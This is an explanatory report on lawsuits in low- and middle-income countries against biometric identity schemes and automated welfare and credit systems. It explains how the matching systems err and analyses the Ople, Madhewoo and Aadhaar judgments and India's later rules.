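# Strategic litigation against algorithmic systems outside wealthy countries

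## The systems, the lawsuits and what counts as a constraint

Strategic litigation against algorithmic systems means suing a government or company over software that identifies, assesses or scores people, to change how the software treats everyone it covers. Since 1998, campaigners in India, Kenya, Jamaica, South Africa, Uganda, Mexico, Brazil and elsewhere have brought such cases over national identity schemes, automated welfare checks and credit scoring. Two of the best-known targets are Aadhaar, the number India ties to a resident's fingerprints, irises and face, and Huduma Namba, a Kenyan plan for a single identity number. "Outside wealthy countries" here means in countries that the World Bank classes as low- or middle-income, based on national income per person.

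Martin (2025) notes in *Strategic litigation and women's and girls' access to justice* that strategic litigation has no established definition. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Strategic Litigation Impacts* (2018) uses a working definition that requires the people who sue to consciously aim at changes beyond relief for the named claimants. The Digital Freedom Fund, which funds digital rights cases in Europe, counts any litigation whose impact reaches beyond the parties. A widow who sues only to recover her own pension, and whose judgment happens to force a ministry to rewrite its software, would meet the second definition but not the first. The Justice Initiative's researchers found many cases like hers, which began with modest aims and gained strategic value later. Here, the term means a lawsuit brought to change a law, policy or practice for many people, not only to help the claimant,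 and it includes cases like the widow's once campaigners take them up.

Public interest litigation is a narrower concept, a procedure that lets people or groups sue on behalf of others whom a measure affects. Much strategic litigation in India, Kenya and South Africa uses it.

### How the systems reach a decision

Biometric authentication checks a person's fingerprint, iris or face against a stored record. *A Tale of Two Errors*, by a fingerprint researcher at the US standards agency NIST, explains how. At enrolment, software converts the finger or face into a mathematical summary called a template. When the person later presents the finger again, the software makes a new template and computes a similarity score between the two. If the score passes a threshold, the system accepts the person. A low threshold lets impostors through (a false match), and a high one turns away the right person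 (a false non-match). No threshold removes both errors, so somebody has to choose which one to tolerate.

In the Indian scheme, a ration shop or other service provider sends a person's Aadhaar number and a fresh fingerprint to a central repository, which compares the print only with the record under that number. According to the technical specification *Aadhaar Authentication API* (2018), from UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, the service returns "yes" or "no" and no personal information. If a fingerprint fails, UIDAI's *Authentication* recommends trying again, trying other fingers, cleaning the scanner or the hand, and, if the problem persists, visiting a centre to update the biometrics. UIDAI also expects service providers to keep another way of identifying people, so that nobody loses food or work because of a bad scan. Several of the lawsuits depend on whether providers do so.

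Even small failure rates matter at Aadhaar's scale. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology reported about 1.42 billion Aadhaar numbers and more than 130 billion authentications in *Issues in Biometric Verification of Aadhaar Cards* (2025), a written reply to parliament. It attributed fingerprint problems to old age, manual labour and users having locked their own biometrics. The member of parliament had also asked whether anyone had surveyed how many genuine beneficiaries lost benefits this way, but the ministry gave no figure. Matching also depends on the quality of the enrolment record, and the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the state auditor, found that faulty records stayed in the database even after the Aadhaar authority improved its methods.

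Automated eligibility checks decide whether a person whose identity is not in dispute should get a benefit. The simplest kind matches database records against a fixed rule, as in South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant. According to Gaertner's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, people apply online and an automated system rejects anyone who appears to have an income above R624. The check can go wrong because money that passes through a bank account may not be income.

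Matching records is harder when the databases have no identifying number in common. Entity resolution software decides whether records in different databases belong to the same person. Amnesty International studied its use in Samagra Vedika, a system the Indian state of Telangana uses to link pension, land, vehicle, electricity and ration records. The same man may be "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one file and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another, so a rule that requires identical spelling would miss the match. The software works in three stages.

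1. It cleans the data and sorts records into blocks of plausible candidates. Telangana had more than 380 million records, and comparing each with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons.
2. Within each block it compares pairs on fields such as name, address, date of birth and father's name, and gives each pair a score for how likely the two are to be one person. A tolerance threshold turns the score into "match" or "no match".
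3. It groups the matching records into a single profile.

Officials then use the profile to look for duplicates, dead pensioners, or assets that a poor household should not have. If the software attaches a stranger's car to a widow's profile, the records list her as a car owner and she loses her rations. Al Jazeera reported such errors in Telangana in January 2024. A stricter matching threshold protects people from these false matches, whereas in a fingerprint scanner it shuts out more eligible people, because they need a match to receive benefits.

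A third technique, the proxy means test, estimates household income instead of looking it up. Its formula adds up weighted indicators such as housing and possessions. States use it where most people earn informally and have no payslips, then rank households by estimated income and pay those below a cut-off. Jordan's government ranks applicants for cash aid with a formula that includes utility consumption. *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?*, from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, criticises the ranking for relying on a single assessment at a fixed moment, while poverty comes and goes. It gives the example of a new mother whom the programme cut off just when she most needed the money.

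Credit scoring estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The lender fits a formula, often a logistic regression, to past loans whose outcomes it knows. The formula gives each characteristic *x* (income, past arrears, length of employment) a weight *b*, calculates *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ, and converts *z* into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A *z* of −2 gives about 12%, and a *z* of −1 about 27%. The lender rescales the result to a score and refuses anyone on the wrong side of a cut-off or charges them more. Where few people have bank histories, loan apps have drawn on phone data such as mobile-money transfers and airtime purchases. A lender learns when a borrower it accepted fails to pay, but it never learns that someone it refused would have paid, so mistaken refusals don't show up in its data.

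### Why a small error rate can exclude many people

Suppose a hypothetical state runs fraud-detection software over 1,000,000 households that receive a food benefit, 50,000 of them ineligible. The software flags 90% of the ineligible households, or 45,000. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 950,000, or 19,000. About 30% of the 64,000 flagged households are therefore eligible. Refusing or removing someone who is entitled to a benefit is called an exclusion error. If officials cut off every flagged household, they make 19,000 exclusion errors.

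A minister could still truthfully announce that the software got 97.6% of households right. It misjudged the 19,000 eligible households and missed 5,000 ineligible ones, which makes 24,000 mistakes in a million. But eligible households outnumber ineligible ones by 19 to 1, so even a low error rate among them puts many on the list. The rarer fraud is, the larger their share of the list becomes. With only 10,000 ineligible households and the same error rates, the software would flag 9,000 households correctly and 19,800 wrongly, so more than two thirds of those on the list would be eligible.

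A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer eligible households but misses more ineligible ones. If it caught 70% of the original 50,000 and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the rest, the list would hold 35,000 ineligible and 4,750 eligible households, and only 12% of the flags would be wrong. But 15,000 ineligible households would keep receiving the benefit instead of 5,000. Amnesty International argues that a government which buys such software to save money has a built-in reason to prefer the looser setting. In court, it is useful to ask how many people were ineligible to begin with, what share of them the system caught, and what share of everyone else it flagged, because an overall accuracy figure doesn't provide any of these numbers.

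### How a public interest case runs

To bring a case, a person needs standing, the legal right to sue. Older common-law rules required a direct personal interest, which suits algorithmic harm badly. A woman whose name disappears from a ration list may not know that software removed it, and may have no money for a lawyer. The *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa* (1996) allows anyone acting in the public interest to go to court over a threat to a right in its Bill of Rights. De Villiers (2021), in *The High Calling of Public Interest Representatives*, welcomes this break with the older rule. In Kenya, a person or association may also sue on behalf of others, and the court may not charge a fee to open the case and must accept informal documents if necessary.

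Claimants often ask immediately for an interim order, a temporary court order that lasts until the case is decided. Kenyan courts call it a conservatory order. The judge weighs how serious the claim looks and what harm waiting would do. This early ruling can matter a great deal for identity schemes, because if the state is allowed to keep enrolling people for two or three years, most of the population will be in the database by the time of judgment, and the state will have a strong argument that it is too late to stop.

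Claimants are usually at a disadvantage on evidence, since the defendant holds the code, the error rates and the contracts. Authorities in Telangana refused requests for the source code of Samagra Vedika, saying a private company had rights over it. Amnesty International then spent a year trying to test a general version of the software from outside and gave up, partly because of the price the company charged. The developer's trade secrets thus shielded the deployer, the state that used the system to make decisions about people. A lawsuit can overcome some of these obstacles. ALT Advisory's *Strategic Litigation Toolkit*, a South African guide for digital rights lawyers, lists disclosure and the defendant's compulsory answers under oath among the reasons to sue. Courts may also admit a friend of the court, an outside body that supplies expertise without representing either side.

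A judgment rarely ends the matter, and an appeal can keep a system running for years after a judge has found it unlawful. On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria found parts of the regulations for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant unconstitutional. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026, nineteen months after the judgment. When a South African High Court declares an Act of Parliament unconstitutional, its order has no force until the Constitutional Court confirms it.

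### What the orders do

In a declaration, the mildest remedy, the court states that a law or practice violates a right and leaves the government to act on the ruling. Quashing goes further and cancels the decision, regulation or contract, which removes the system's legal basis.

Judges hesitate to quash a system that pays people's pensions, but South African courts can declare one invalid without stopping it immediately. Section 172 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa* obliges a court to declare an unconstitutional law or act invalid, but lets it suspend the declaration, on conditions, while the authorities correct the fault. The unlawful rule still applies during the suspension. In June 2017 the Constitutional Court of South Africa gave Parliament 24 months to fix provisions on the detention of migrants, but Parliament had not fixed them when the period expired in June 2019.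 Governments may also ask for more time, as in *Minister of Cooperative Governance and Traditional Affairs v Speaker* (2025). Section 172 also lets a court limit the retrospective effect of its order. This can matter more than the finding of illegality to people whom a system has already refused, because their refusals may stand.

A structural interdict leaves a system running but makes the state repair it and report back to the court. Corruption Watch's *Court oversight enhances democracy* illustrates this with a R10 billion contract to pay South Africa's social grants. The Constitutional Court declared the contract invalid, suspended the declaration so that payments could continue, and ordered the grants agency to run a new tender and report at each stage. This remedy fits a broken welfare system better than the others, but it needs judges willing to supervise officials for a long time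 and a claimant who can afford to keep returning to court. None of these orders by itself gets anyone paid. The court must also order compensation, back payment or reinstatement, and the claimant must have asked for it.

### The main legal arguments

Six arguments recur in these lawsuits. One is legality, the requirement that a state intrusion on rights rest on a valid law. It is a strong argument when a government launches a scheme by executive order or circular, but a government that loses on this ground can often revive the scheme by passing a statute.

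Proportionality is a test of whether a measure limits a right no more than its legitimate aim justifies. Judges consider what the scheme achieves, how deeply it intrudes and whether a less intrusive measure would work. In Kenya, the state must prove that the limit is justified.

Data protection law puts duties on anyone who handles personal data, including companies. Some of these statutes require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of the risks, before high-risk processing begins. Proving that a DPIA is missing is far easier than proving that a policy is disproportionate.

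Fair procedure covers notice, reasons and a real chance to contest a decision. The Digital Freedom Fund's goals for welfare cases include telling people that a machine made the decision and how to have a human review it.

Litigants can use social rights, such as those to food, health care and social security, to argue that a system keeps people from getting what the state owes them. These rights help in court only where a constitution or statute lets judges enforce them.

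Equality arguments concern who bears a system's errors. If fingerprint checks fail most often for old people and manual labourers, requiring the checks of everyone puts those groups at a disadvantage.

### Measuring the result

ALT Advisory distinguishes success, meaning a favourable judgment, from impact, meaning progress towards what the client wanted, and notes that either can occur without the other. The Open Society Justice Initiative divides impact into material change for the people affected, instrumental change in law and policy, and non-material change in attitudes and public debate. Non-material change is the hardest to attribute to a lawsuit, so this report assesses each case below on the other two, using the same questions. After the case, was the system stopped, altered, delayed, left unchanged, or replaced by a successor system, meaning a new scheme that does much of what the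 stopped one did? Did the people it had excluded receive restored benefits, arrears or compensation?

This report judges outcomes as of December 2026, since a system may be delayed in one year and replaced in another. The Justice Initiative illustrates the problem with the American school desegregation ruling of 1954, which looked weak in the late 1950s, strong by the early 1980s and weaker again once schools resegregated. It is harder to tell whether a lawsuit caused a change, because governments also drop or change software after elections, budget changes and supplier failures. This report therefore gives a lawsuit full credit only where the change follows from an order or from steps that officials took to meet one. The Justice Initiative also cites Richard Abel's study of the legal struggle against apartheid, which concluded that law "can restrain the state but rarely compel it". If that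 holds for software, courts should be better at halting a scheme before launch than at repairing one already used to decide who gets food.

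## 1998 to 2018: the first identity cases and the Aadhaar judgment

In the Philippines, the Supreme Court stopped a national identity scheme before anyone had received a card. President Fidel Ramos created the scheme in December 1996 through Administrative Order No. 308. Each person would get a Population Reference Number linking their files across government agencies, and biometrics would tie the number to its holder. Senator Blas Ople petitioned the court on 24 January 1997, the day after newspapers finished publishing the order. The court suspended the scheme on 8 April 1997 and struck it down in July 1998.

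The government argued that the case was premature because officials had not yet written the implementing rules. The Supreme Court of the Philippines, in *Blas F. Ople vs. Ruben D. Torres* (1998), replied that no rules could cure the order's defects. Officials had also started work without the rules, as the social security agency had invited bids to manufacture the cards five days before Ople sued. As a senator, Ople had standing to claim that the president had taken over Congress's power to make laws.

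Justice Reynato Puno, writing for the court, gave two grounds. The first was that the president lacked the power to issue the order. A president may issue orders about the internal running of government, but this one changed the relationship between citizens and the state, which only Congress could do. The dissenting judges argued that the order imposed no duty on anyone. Puno replied that everyone has to deal with the government, so nobody can refuse to get the card if agencies ask for it.

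The second ground was privacy. Puno required the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn measure. He wrote that the interest was debatable but the drafting was plainly too loose. The order did not specify which parts of the body officials could scan, who could see the data, or for what purpose. The government's lawyer had said the system would also produce population data for planning. The confidentiality laws that the court examined covered the statistics office and the social security agency, and it was unclear whether they applied to the other agencies in the scheme. Justice Santiago Kapunan, dissenting, thought the fears speculative. He argued that one tamper-proof card would replace several papers and cut queues, and that making offices work better was the president's job.

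The vote was eight to six, with firmer support for the legality ground than for the privacy ground. Justice Artemio Panganiban, whose opinion Justice Hilario Davide joined, agreed only that a president could not create such a system alone, and wanted to leave privacy until Congress had passed a law. Later governments took account of the ruling. In 2005 President Gloria Arroyo ordered agencies that already issued identity cards to adopt a common format, and the Supreme Court upheld that order, according to the Philippine law firm PNL Law. In August 2018 an Act of Congress established a full successor system with fingerprints, iris scans and facial images. The Act lists the data that officials may collect and sets penalties for misuse, both of which were missing from Ramos's order. The lawsuit clearly stopped the original system in 1998, but it explains less of the twenty-year gap, since Congress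 could have legislated at any time.

### Mauritius: fingerprints on the card, not in the register

Mauritius had a statute, so Ople's winning argument was not available there. In 2013 parliament changed the identity card law to require every adult citizen to apply for a card with a chip and give fingerprints for it. The maximum penalties were a fine of 100,000 rupees and five years in prison. By September 2014 more than 850,000 people had applied. Maharajah Madhewoo, who had not applied, challenged the law in the Supreme Court of Mauritius.

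Madhewoo had to rely on a narrow right in section 9 of the Mauritian constitution, which protects people against searches of their person or property without consent. In May 2015 the judges held that compulsory fingerprinting is such a search, then considered separately whether the state could justify taking the prints and keeping them. They allowed the state to take the prints because project managers had testified that the old cards failed to prevent identity fraud, and because they thought the intrusion was limited. They did not allow it to keep the prints in a central register, because the data protection law gave too little security and no judge controlled access. In the Manila case the government had to justify the limit on the right, but under the Mauritian constitution a limit on this right stands unless someone shows that it is not reasonably justifiable in a democratic society.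 Madhewoo showed this for storage through the evidence of his expert witness.

The government complied. It repealed the regulations and kept fingerprints on the register only while it produced a card, then destroyed them. The card's chip held "minutiae", the details of a print that software uses for matching. A project manager testified that nobody could rebuild the fingerprint image from them.

Madhewoo appealed against the compulsory taking of prints to the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for Mauritius, and lost in *Madhewoo v The State of Mauritius* (2016). Lord Hodge wrote that the Privy Council would be slow to overturn a local court's judgment about its own society. He also noted that the government's compliance with the Mauritian court's ruling might make the identity scheme less effective. Minutiae stored on a card can show that the person holding it is its owner,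 but to catch someone who applies twice under different names, software must compare the new prints with everyone else's in a central store. The Mauritian court's ruling therefore removed the function that the Indian government valued most in Aadhaar.

Madhewoo then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears individual complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The committee's press release, *Mauritius* (2021), says it found a violation of privacy because Mauritius had not given sufficient guarantees for the data on the card. Two members dissented, according to the UN catalogue's record of the committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021). The committee asked the government to review its grounds for storing fingerprints on cards, Biometric Update reported in *UN finds storing biometric data on Mauritius ID cards violates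 privacy*, but it cannot enforce such requests. Its criticism that Mauritius had not explained how it protected the cards is easier to defend than a broader claim by Garden Court North Chambers, a group of English barristers. Their note, *UN Human Rights Committee holds that the Mauritius ID card scheme is*, calls storage on the card "manifestly worse" than the database. That is hard to accept as a general rule, since a thief must steal cards one at a time, while a single database breach exposes everyone.

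### Six years of waiting in India

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge of the Karnataka High Court, petitioned the Supreme Court of India against Aadhaar in 2012. He could make the argument that had won in Manila, because the government had set up UIDAI by executive notification in January 2009 and no statute authorised it to collect fingerprints. The government had introduced a bill in 2010 to give UIDAI a statutory basis, but a parliamentary committee rejected it in December 2011. Enrolment continued anyway, and about 200 million people had numbers when Puttaswamy sued.

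The judges never stopped enrolment, but they restricted how Aadhaar could be used. In September 2013 they issued an interim order that nobody should suffer for lack of an Aadhaar card, even if some authority had made it mandatory. In March 2014 they barred UIDAI from sharing biometrics without the person's consent. In August 2015 they limited use of the number to food rations, kerosene and cooking gas. Two months later they added rural employment wages, pensions, provident funds and a bank account scheme for the poor. Use of the number was to be voluntary in all of these schemes.

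These orders protected people who had no Aadhaar number, but they did not slow the growth of the database. They also depended on local officials to obey them. A labourer turned away by a ration dealer had to know that a court in Delhi had forbidden this, and then find someone to make the dealer comply. Parliament had meanwhile passed a statute that ministries relied on to make Aadhaar a condition of 252 schemes by the end of November 2017, by the petitioners' count.

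The longest delay in the Aadhaar case began in 2015, when the Attorney General argued for the government that Indians had no fundamental right to privacy. He cited judgments from 1954 and 1962 by benches of eight and six judges. Only a larger bench could settle the point, so the case waited two more years. On 24 August 2017, nine judges held unanimously that privacy is part of the constitutional right to life and personal liberty. EFF, an American digital rights group, called the ruling a watershed in India's constitutional history. The state could still limit privacy through a law that had a legitimate aim and used proportionate means. One of the opinions listed preventing the waste of welfare benefits as a legitimate aim. The nine judges left Aadhaar itself to a smaller bench.

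By the time five judges heard the case in early 2018, more than 1.1 billion people had enrolled. The Aadhaar Act of March 2016 had supplied the missing statute, and its Section 59 declared everything done since 2009 to be valid. A ruling against the scheme in 2013 would have sent the government back to parliament, where a committee had already rejected the scheme. By 2018, the argument that Aadhaar lacked a legal basis could apply only to the early enrolments, and it failed even there. The majority upheld Section 59 partly because cancelling those enrolments would have forced hundreds of millions of people to enrol again. They allowed people enrolled before the Act to refuse consent and leave the scheme, but anyone who wanted welfare would still need the number. The delay did help campaigners in one way, because the government's attempt to deny the right to privacy led to the ruling that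 established it. Lawyers can use that ruling in cases far beyond Aadhaar.

### The government's case on fraud and leakage

The government's defence rested on a real and costly problem. Its lawyers said that India spent about 3% of its national output on welfare and that roughly half of it did not reach the people it was meant for. Rajiv Gandhi, when prime minister, had put the share of each rupee that arrived at 15 paise, or 15%. The Attorney General supported the claim with a long run of official studies:

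- In 2000 the state auditor counted 19.3 million bogus ration cards in 13 states.
- In 2005 the Planning Commission estimated that grain leaking through "ghost" cards, issued to households that did not exist, came to 16.67% nationally.
- The Economic Survey of 2014–15, an annual government report, found that households consumed only 59% of the subsidised kerosene that states allocated.
- In the rural employment scheme, researchers found workers who did one day's work while the register credited them with 33. Officials paid them for one day and someone else took the other 32 days' wages.

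Only a system that compares each new applicant with everyone already enrolled can reliably find ghosts and duplicates. Ration cards and voter cards did not allow this comparison, and they were hard to use outside the holder's home district.

The lawyers also argued that Aadhaar promoted inclusion. Many of the poorest Indians could not claim what the state owed them because they had no passport, tax number or other accepted proof of identity, whereas a biometric number required little paperwork. They argued that Aadhaar therefore served the right to food, and that a thief who drew a dead man's rations violated that right. The government could add that the Supreme Court itself had spent years ordering states to identify the hungry correctly, and had approved a committee's proposal to link ration cards to Aadhaar.

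The petitioners did not deny the leakage but divided it into three kinds. In identity fraud, someone claims under a false or duplicate name. In eligibility fraud, a real person who is too well off to qualify gets a poor household's card. In quantity fraud, the dealer hands over four kilos, records five and sells the fifth. A fingerprint check can stop the first kind, but a dealer can still hand over too little to a customer whose print matches. The petitioners said that, according to their studies, most of the losses came from the other two kinds, and that the government had produced no figures to the contrary.

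They also disputed the official claim that deleting 23.3 million ration cards had saved 140 billion rupees. They said many of the deletions predated any link to Aadhaar, and others affected people who were entitled to rations but had failed to link their cards, so the government was counting exclusion errors as savings.

One of the Attorney General's own examples partly supports them. Four states removed 3.7 million fake or ineligible cards between July 2006 and July 2010, before UIDAI had issued its first number, so ordinary checks could evidently find many such cards without Aadhaar. They might still have found fewer than Aadhaar could, and nobody measured the difference for the judges.

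### How the majority reached proportionality

On 26 September 2018, the Supreme Court of India upheld the core of the Aadhaar Act by four votes to one in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*. Justice A. K. Sikri wrote for himself and two others, and Justice Ashok Bhushan agreed in a separate opinion. The majority first accepted Puno's point from 1998. Section 7 of the Act lets the government require Aadhaar for subsidies, benefits or services, so a scheme that is voluntary on paper becomes compulsory for anyone who needs them. The judges therefore had to justify the intrusion on privacy. They found that it had a basis in law (the 2016 Act) and a legitimate aim (getting welfare to the right people), and then applied a four-stage proportionality test.

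At the first stage, the court decides whether the goal is important enough to limit a right. Sikri found that it was, citing Indian rulings that had turned food, shelter and schooling into enforceable entitlements. The petitioners had not seriously questioned parliament's good faith, so this stage was easy to satisfy.

At the second stage, the court considers whether the measure helps to achieve the goal. Sikri reasoned that duplicate and bogus cards had drained the schemes, that each person can hold only one Aadhaar number, and that checking it at delivery stops impostors from collecting benefits. Only a rational link is required at this stage, so it did not matter how much of the leakage came from identity fraud.

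That question belonged to the third stage, necessity, which asks whether something less intrusive would work equally well. The majority had said they would look at alternatives more closely than courts usually do, following the legal scholar David Bilchitz's proposal that judges list the options and assess how effective and intrusive each one is. The necessity finding takes a single paragraph. Sikri wrote that past malpractice left no alternative to Aadhaar and that the petitioners had failed to suggest one when asked. But his own summary of their case lists food coupons, digitised records, doorstep delivery, text-message alerts, public audits and telephone helplines, along with several existing identity documents. It also records the government's reply to their proposal of smart cards. The judges may have had good reasons to think these options weaker, but they did not give them. The judgment's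 reasoning is thinnest at this stage, where the government's evidence was also weakest.

The fourth stage weighs the benefit against the harm to the person whose right is at stake. Sikri first weighed the public interest against the loss of privacy, which he thought minimal because UIDAI collects no data on religion, caste or income, answers identity checks only with yes or no, and does not learn where or why they are made. He then weighed two rights of the same person, privacy and a decent standard of living, both of which he traced to human dignity. Since Aadhaar helped the poor to receive food with little loss of privacy, he concluded that the balance favoured the scheme.

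Posing the question this way greatly helped the government, because it left out the possibility that a person could give a fingerprint and still not receive the food. A person whose fingerprint the scanner rejects loses some privacy and gets no food, so there is no benefit to weigh against the lost privacy. Sikri took up exclusion only after he had finished the balancing, among what he called "incidental aspects".

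### What the judges upheld and what they struck down

The majority upheld Section 7 for welfare that the central government pays for from its main account, the Consolidated Fund, but not for benefits that people have earned, such as a civil servant's pension. Neither schools admitting pupils nor examination boards could demand Aadhaar. No child could lose a benefit for lack of an Aadhaar number, and children whose parents had enrolled them could leave the scheme on reaching adulthood. The judges also upheld the duty to link Aadhaar to income tax numbers, because a statute imposed it and it would help stop people from using several tax numbers to hide income.

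Section 57 had let private companies use Aadhaar on the basis of a contract alone. The judges struck down that part because a contract is not a law and the arrangement allowed companies to exploit people's biometrics. They quashed a 2017 government circular that made phone companies re-verify every subscriber through Aadhaar, again because no law backed it. They also struck down a rule that required people to link their bank accounts to Aadhaar. They found it disproportionate because it treated every account holder as a suspected money launderer and cut people off from their own money if they did not comply.

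The majority in the Aadhaar judgment reduced the time UIDAI could keep authentication records from five and a half years to six months. It also struck down a provision that let a mid-ranking official disclose personal data for national security, and invited parliament to replace it with one that involved a more senior officer and preferably a judge in the decision.

Most of these wins were based on legality, and in 2019 parliament passed a law allowing banks and phone companies to use Aadhaar again. The restrictions on keeping data and on children were based on proportionality and were harder to undo.

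### How the majority treated failed authentications

UIDAI claimed that its biometrics were 99.76% accurate. The petitioners applied the remaining 0.24% to everyone enrolled and calculated that about 2.76 million people might fail authentication. Justice Sikri replied that if the judges scrapped Aadhaar, the 99.76% would suffer, and that a project of such value could not be "crucified on the unproven plea of exclusion of some". His argument holds only if people whose prints match would get nothing without the scheme, but many of them had drawn rations with a paper card for years. They stood to lose only what Aadhaar had added, and the size of that gain was in dispute.

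The 0.232% figure was a poor guide to what happens at a ration shop, because it measured failures per check rather than the share of people affected. If checks fail at random and a household is checked twelve times a year, about 2.7% of households will meet at least one failure in the year. If the same worn fingers fail each time, fewer households will be affected, but they will be affected every month. Collection can also fail for reasons other than matching. The petitioners listed six conditions for success: a correct link between the card and the number, a readable fingerprint, a phone signal, electricity, a working machine and a responsive server. If each condition held on 98% of visits, independently of the others, all six would hold on only 89%. The household would then go home without grain about one time in nine, unless it tried again or the dealer had another way to identify it.

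The petitioners also cited much worse figures, with authentication failures as high as 49% in the state of Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan. Sikri set aside the evidence on exclusion because it came from individuals and campaign groups, the government disputed it and nobody had tested it. But those two figures came from the government's own Economic Survey, a series that the Attorney General was citing in Aadhaar's favour. Bhushan added that nothing in the record showed more people going without benefits after the Act than before it. The petitioners could hardly have proved such an increase, because the ministries and states that ran the schemes held the records. UIDAI could not have helped much either, because it does not know the purpose of a check. The majority had praised this as a safeguard for privacy, and they relied on it again in dealing with exclusion, observing that some failures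 might have had nothing to do with welfare.

The judges set official assurances against the petitioners' evidence. The Attorney General said that Section 7 did not require anyone to refuse food after a failed match, that people could prove their identity in other ways, and that officials fixed problems promptly when they heard of them. He produced a UIDAI circular of October 2017 to that effect, and the majority held that the circular resolved the problem. They called the scheme a "work in progress", suggested that the regulations should provide for other proof of identity, and declared that "no person rightfully entitled to the benefits shall be denied the same".

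The judges' caution is defensible, since they were working from written evidence without cross-examination, and striking down an Act of Parliament on contested studies would have been a drastic step. But they had milder options. In the right-to-food litigation, which Sikri cited at length, the same court had ordered the government to identify hungry households, issue them cards and accept inspections and reporting duties. Here the judges did not require the government to count or report failed authentications, or to compensate people refused benefits because authentication failed. Nor did they settle how often people had to authenticate. The petitioners described monthly checks for food grain, while Sikri wrote that most schemes needed one check and a few needed one a year. The court left field researchers to find out whether the assurances held at the ration shop.

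### Chandrachud's dissent and the 2021 review

Justice D. Y. Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act. "Dignity of individuals cannot be made subject to algorithms," he said. According to a summary of his opinion by BloombergQuint, an Indian business news outlet, he found that the programme had failed to account for flaws that shut out eligible people, and that the government had not shown it to be necessary or proportionate. He started from the same test as the majority but put the burden of proof on the state, so gaps in the evidence counted against Aadhaar. He also objected that nobody was responsible for ensuring that the data in the central database were genuine, that the Act did not address UIDAI's liability, and that people whose biometrics no longer matched had no clear way to update them.

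His other main ground concerned how parliament had passed the Act. Under Article 110 of the constitution, a money bill contains only provisions on matters such as taxation, borrowing and spending from the Consolidated Fund. The upper house can suggest changes to a money bill, but the lower house can reject them. In 2016 the government had no majority in the upper house, and the Speaker of the lower house certified the Aadhaar bill as a money bill. The upper house proposed amendments, including a right to leave the scheme, and the lower house rejected them the same day.

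The majority accepted the certificate. They held that Section 7, which concerned spending from the Consolidated Fund, was the core of the Act and that the other provisions supported it. Chandrachud, dissenting, took the word "only" at face value. Because the Act also created a public authority and a national database, defined crimes and opened the system to private companies, he called its passage as a money bill a fraud on the constitution. The dissent is stronger on this point. The lower house could overrule the upper house in March 2016 because the bill was treated as a money bill, and at that time Section 57 still let companies use Aadhaar by contract. The judges removed that power two and a half years later, too late to give the upper house a say in whether the bill passed.

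Chandrachud would have barred any use of the data for a year and ordered its destruction if parliament had not passed a sound law by then. That remedy reflected the seriousness of the violation, but it would have forced every ration shop and pension office to return to older documents at once, the disruption the majority feared. His reasoning had more influence abroad, notably in Jamaica, than in India.

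Several petitioners asked the court to review the judgment. Before it ruled on their requests, in a 2019 case about tribunals, another five-judge bench doubted the Aadhaar majority's approach to money bills and referred the question to seven judges. Chandrachud wanted to keep the review petitions open until the seven judges had ruled. In January 2021 his four colleagues dismissed them, holding that a later change in the law or a later ruling by another bench is not by itself a reason to reopen a judgment.

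## 2018 to 2026: India after the Aadhaar judgment

The ban on companies using Aadhaar on the basis of a contract lasted just over five months. On 2 March 2019 the Indian government issued an ordinance, a temporary law that lapses unless parliament adopts it, which let companies check customers' Aadhaar numbers again. Parliament replaced the ordinance with an Act that July. The Act let phone companies and banks verify customers through Aadhaar if the customers agreed, according to Deccan Herald's *SC notice to Centre, UIDAI on plea on Aadhaar use*. Under the conditions described in Businessworld's *MeitY proposes rules to enable other entities for Aadhaar authentication*, other companies had to satisfy UIDAI that they met its privacy and security standards, and they needed either another law that permitted the check or a purpose that the government had prescribed.

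Shashi Tharoor, an opposition member, objected in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that the judges had found compulsory Aadhaar checks by private firms unconstitutional. The government could answer that the new checks were voluntary. It could also answer the judges' objection that a contract is not a law, because parliament had now passed a law. But the judges had also objected that Section 57 let companies exploit people's biometrics, and a new statute does not by itself remove that objection.

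In March 2019, UIDAI began charging companies 20 rupees each time they used Aadhaar to complete a customer's identity file and half a rupee for each yes-or-no check, according to Inc42's *SC To Hear Plea Challenging Aadhaar Usage By Private Entities*. The fees may only cover UIDAI's costs, but opponents could now point out that UIDAI was charging companies to use a database that many people had joined to get food.

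### The 2025 rules and a challenge without a hearing

In 2020 the IT ministry (MeitY) issued rules allowing Aadhaar checks for three purposes beyond their use by banks and phone companies: running digital platforms for good governance, preventing the waste of welfare benefits, and "enablement of innovation and the spread of knowledge". The checks had to be voluntary, and only government ministries and departments could apply to make them.

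On 31 January 2025 the ministry allowed private companies to use Aadhaar verification for the same purposes. A company now writes a proposal explaining how its use fits one of the purposes and why it is "in the interest of state", according to the rules quoted in ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025). It sends the proposal to the central or state ministry responsible for its field, which forwards it with a recommendation. UIDAI then examines the proposal, and MeitY decides whether to approve it.

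In its *Notification of Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance* (2025), MeitY says it expects easier access to e-commerce, travel, tourism, hospitality and health services, and transactions that both sides can trust. This is a reasonable aim in a country where many people have no passport or tax number to show a hotel. But the permitted purposes are so broad that almost any app that sells something could call itself an innovation, so in practice officials decide case by case which companies can use Aadhaar authentication. In Manila in 1998, Justice Puno objected to an identity order with similarly open-ended purposes. Prasanna S, an advocate at the Supreme Court, said the 2025 rules attempt "to virtually re-legislate what was struck down", according to ID Tech's *India expands Aadhaar authentication access to private sector under new rules*.

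How voluntary the checks are will depend on the alternative. If a hotel checks in Aadhaar users in a minute and sends everyone else to a counter with a two-hour queue, few guests will use their right to refuse. The majority in 2018 accepted that a nominally voluntary welfare scheme can be compulsory in practice, but no court has yet applied that reasoning to a company.

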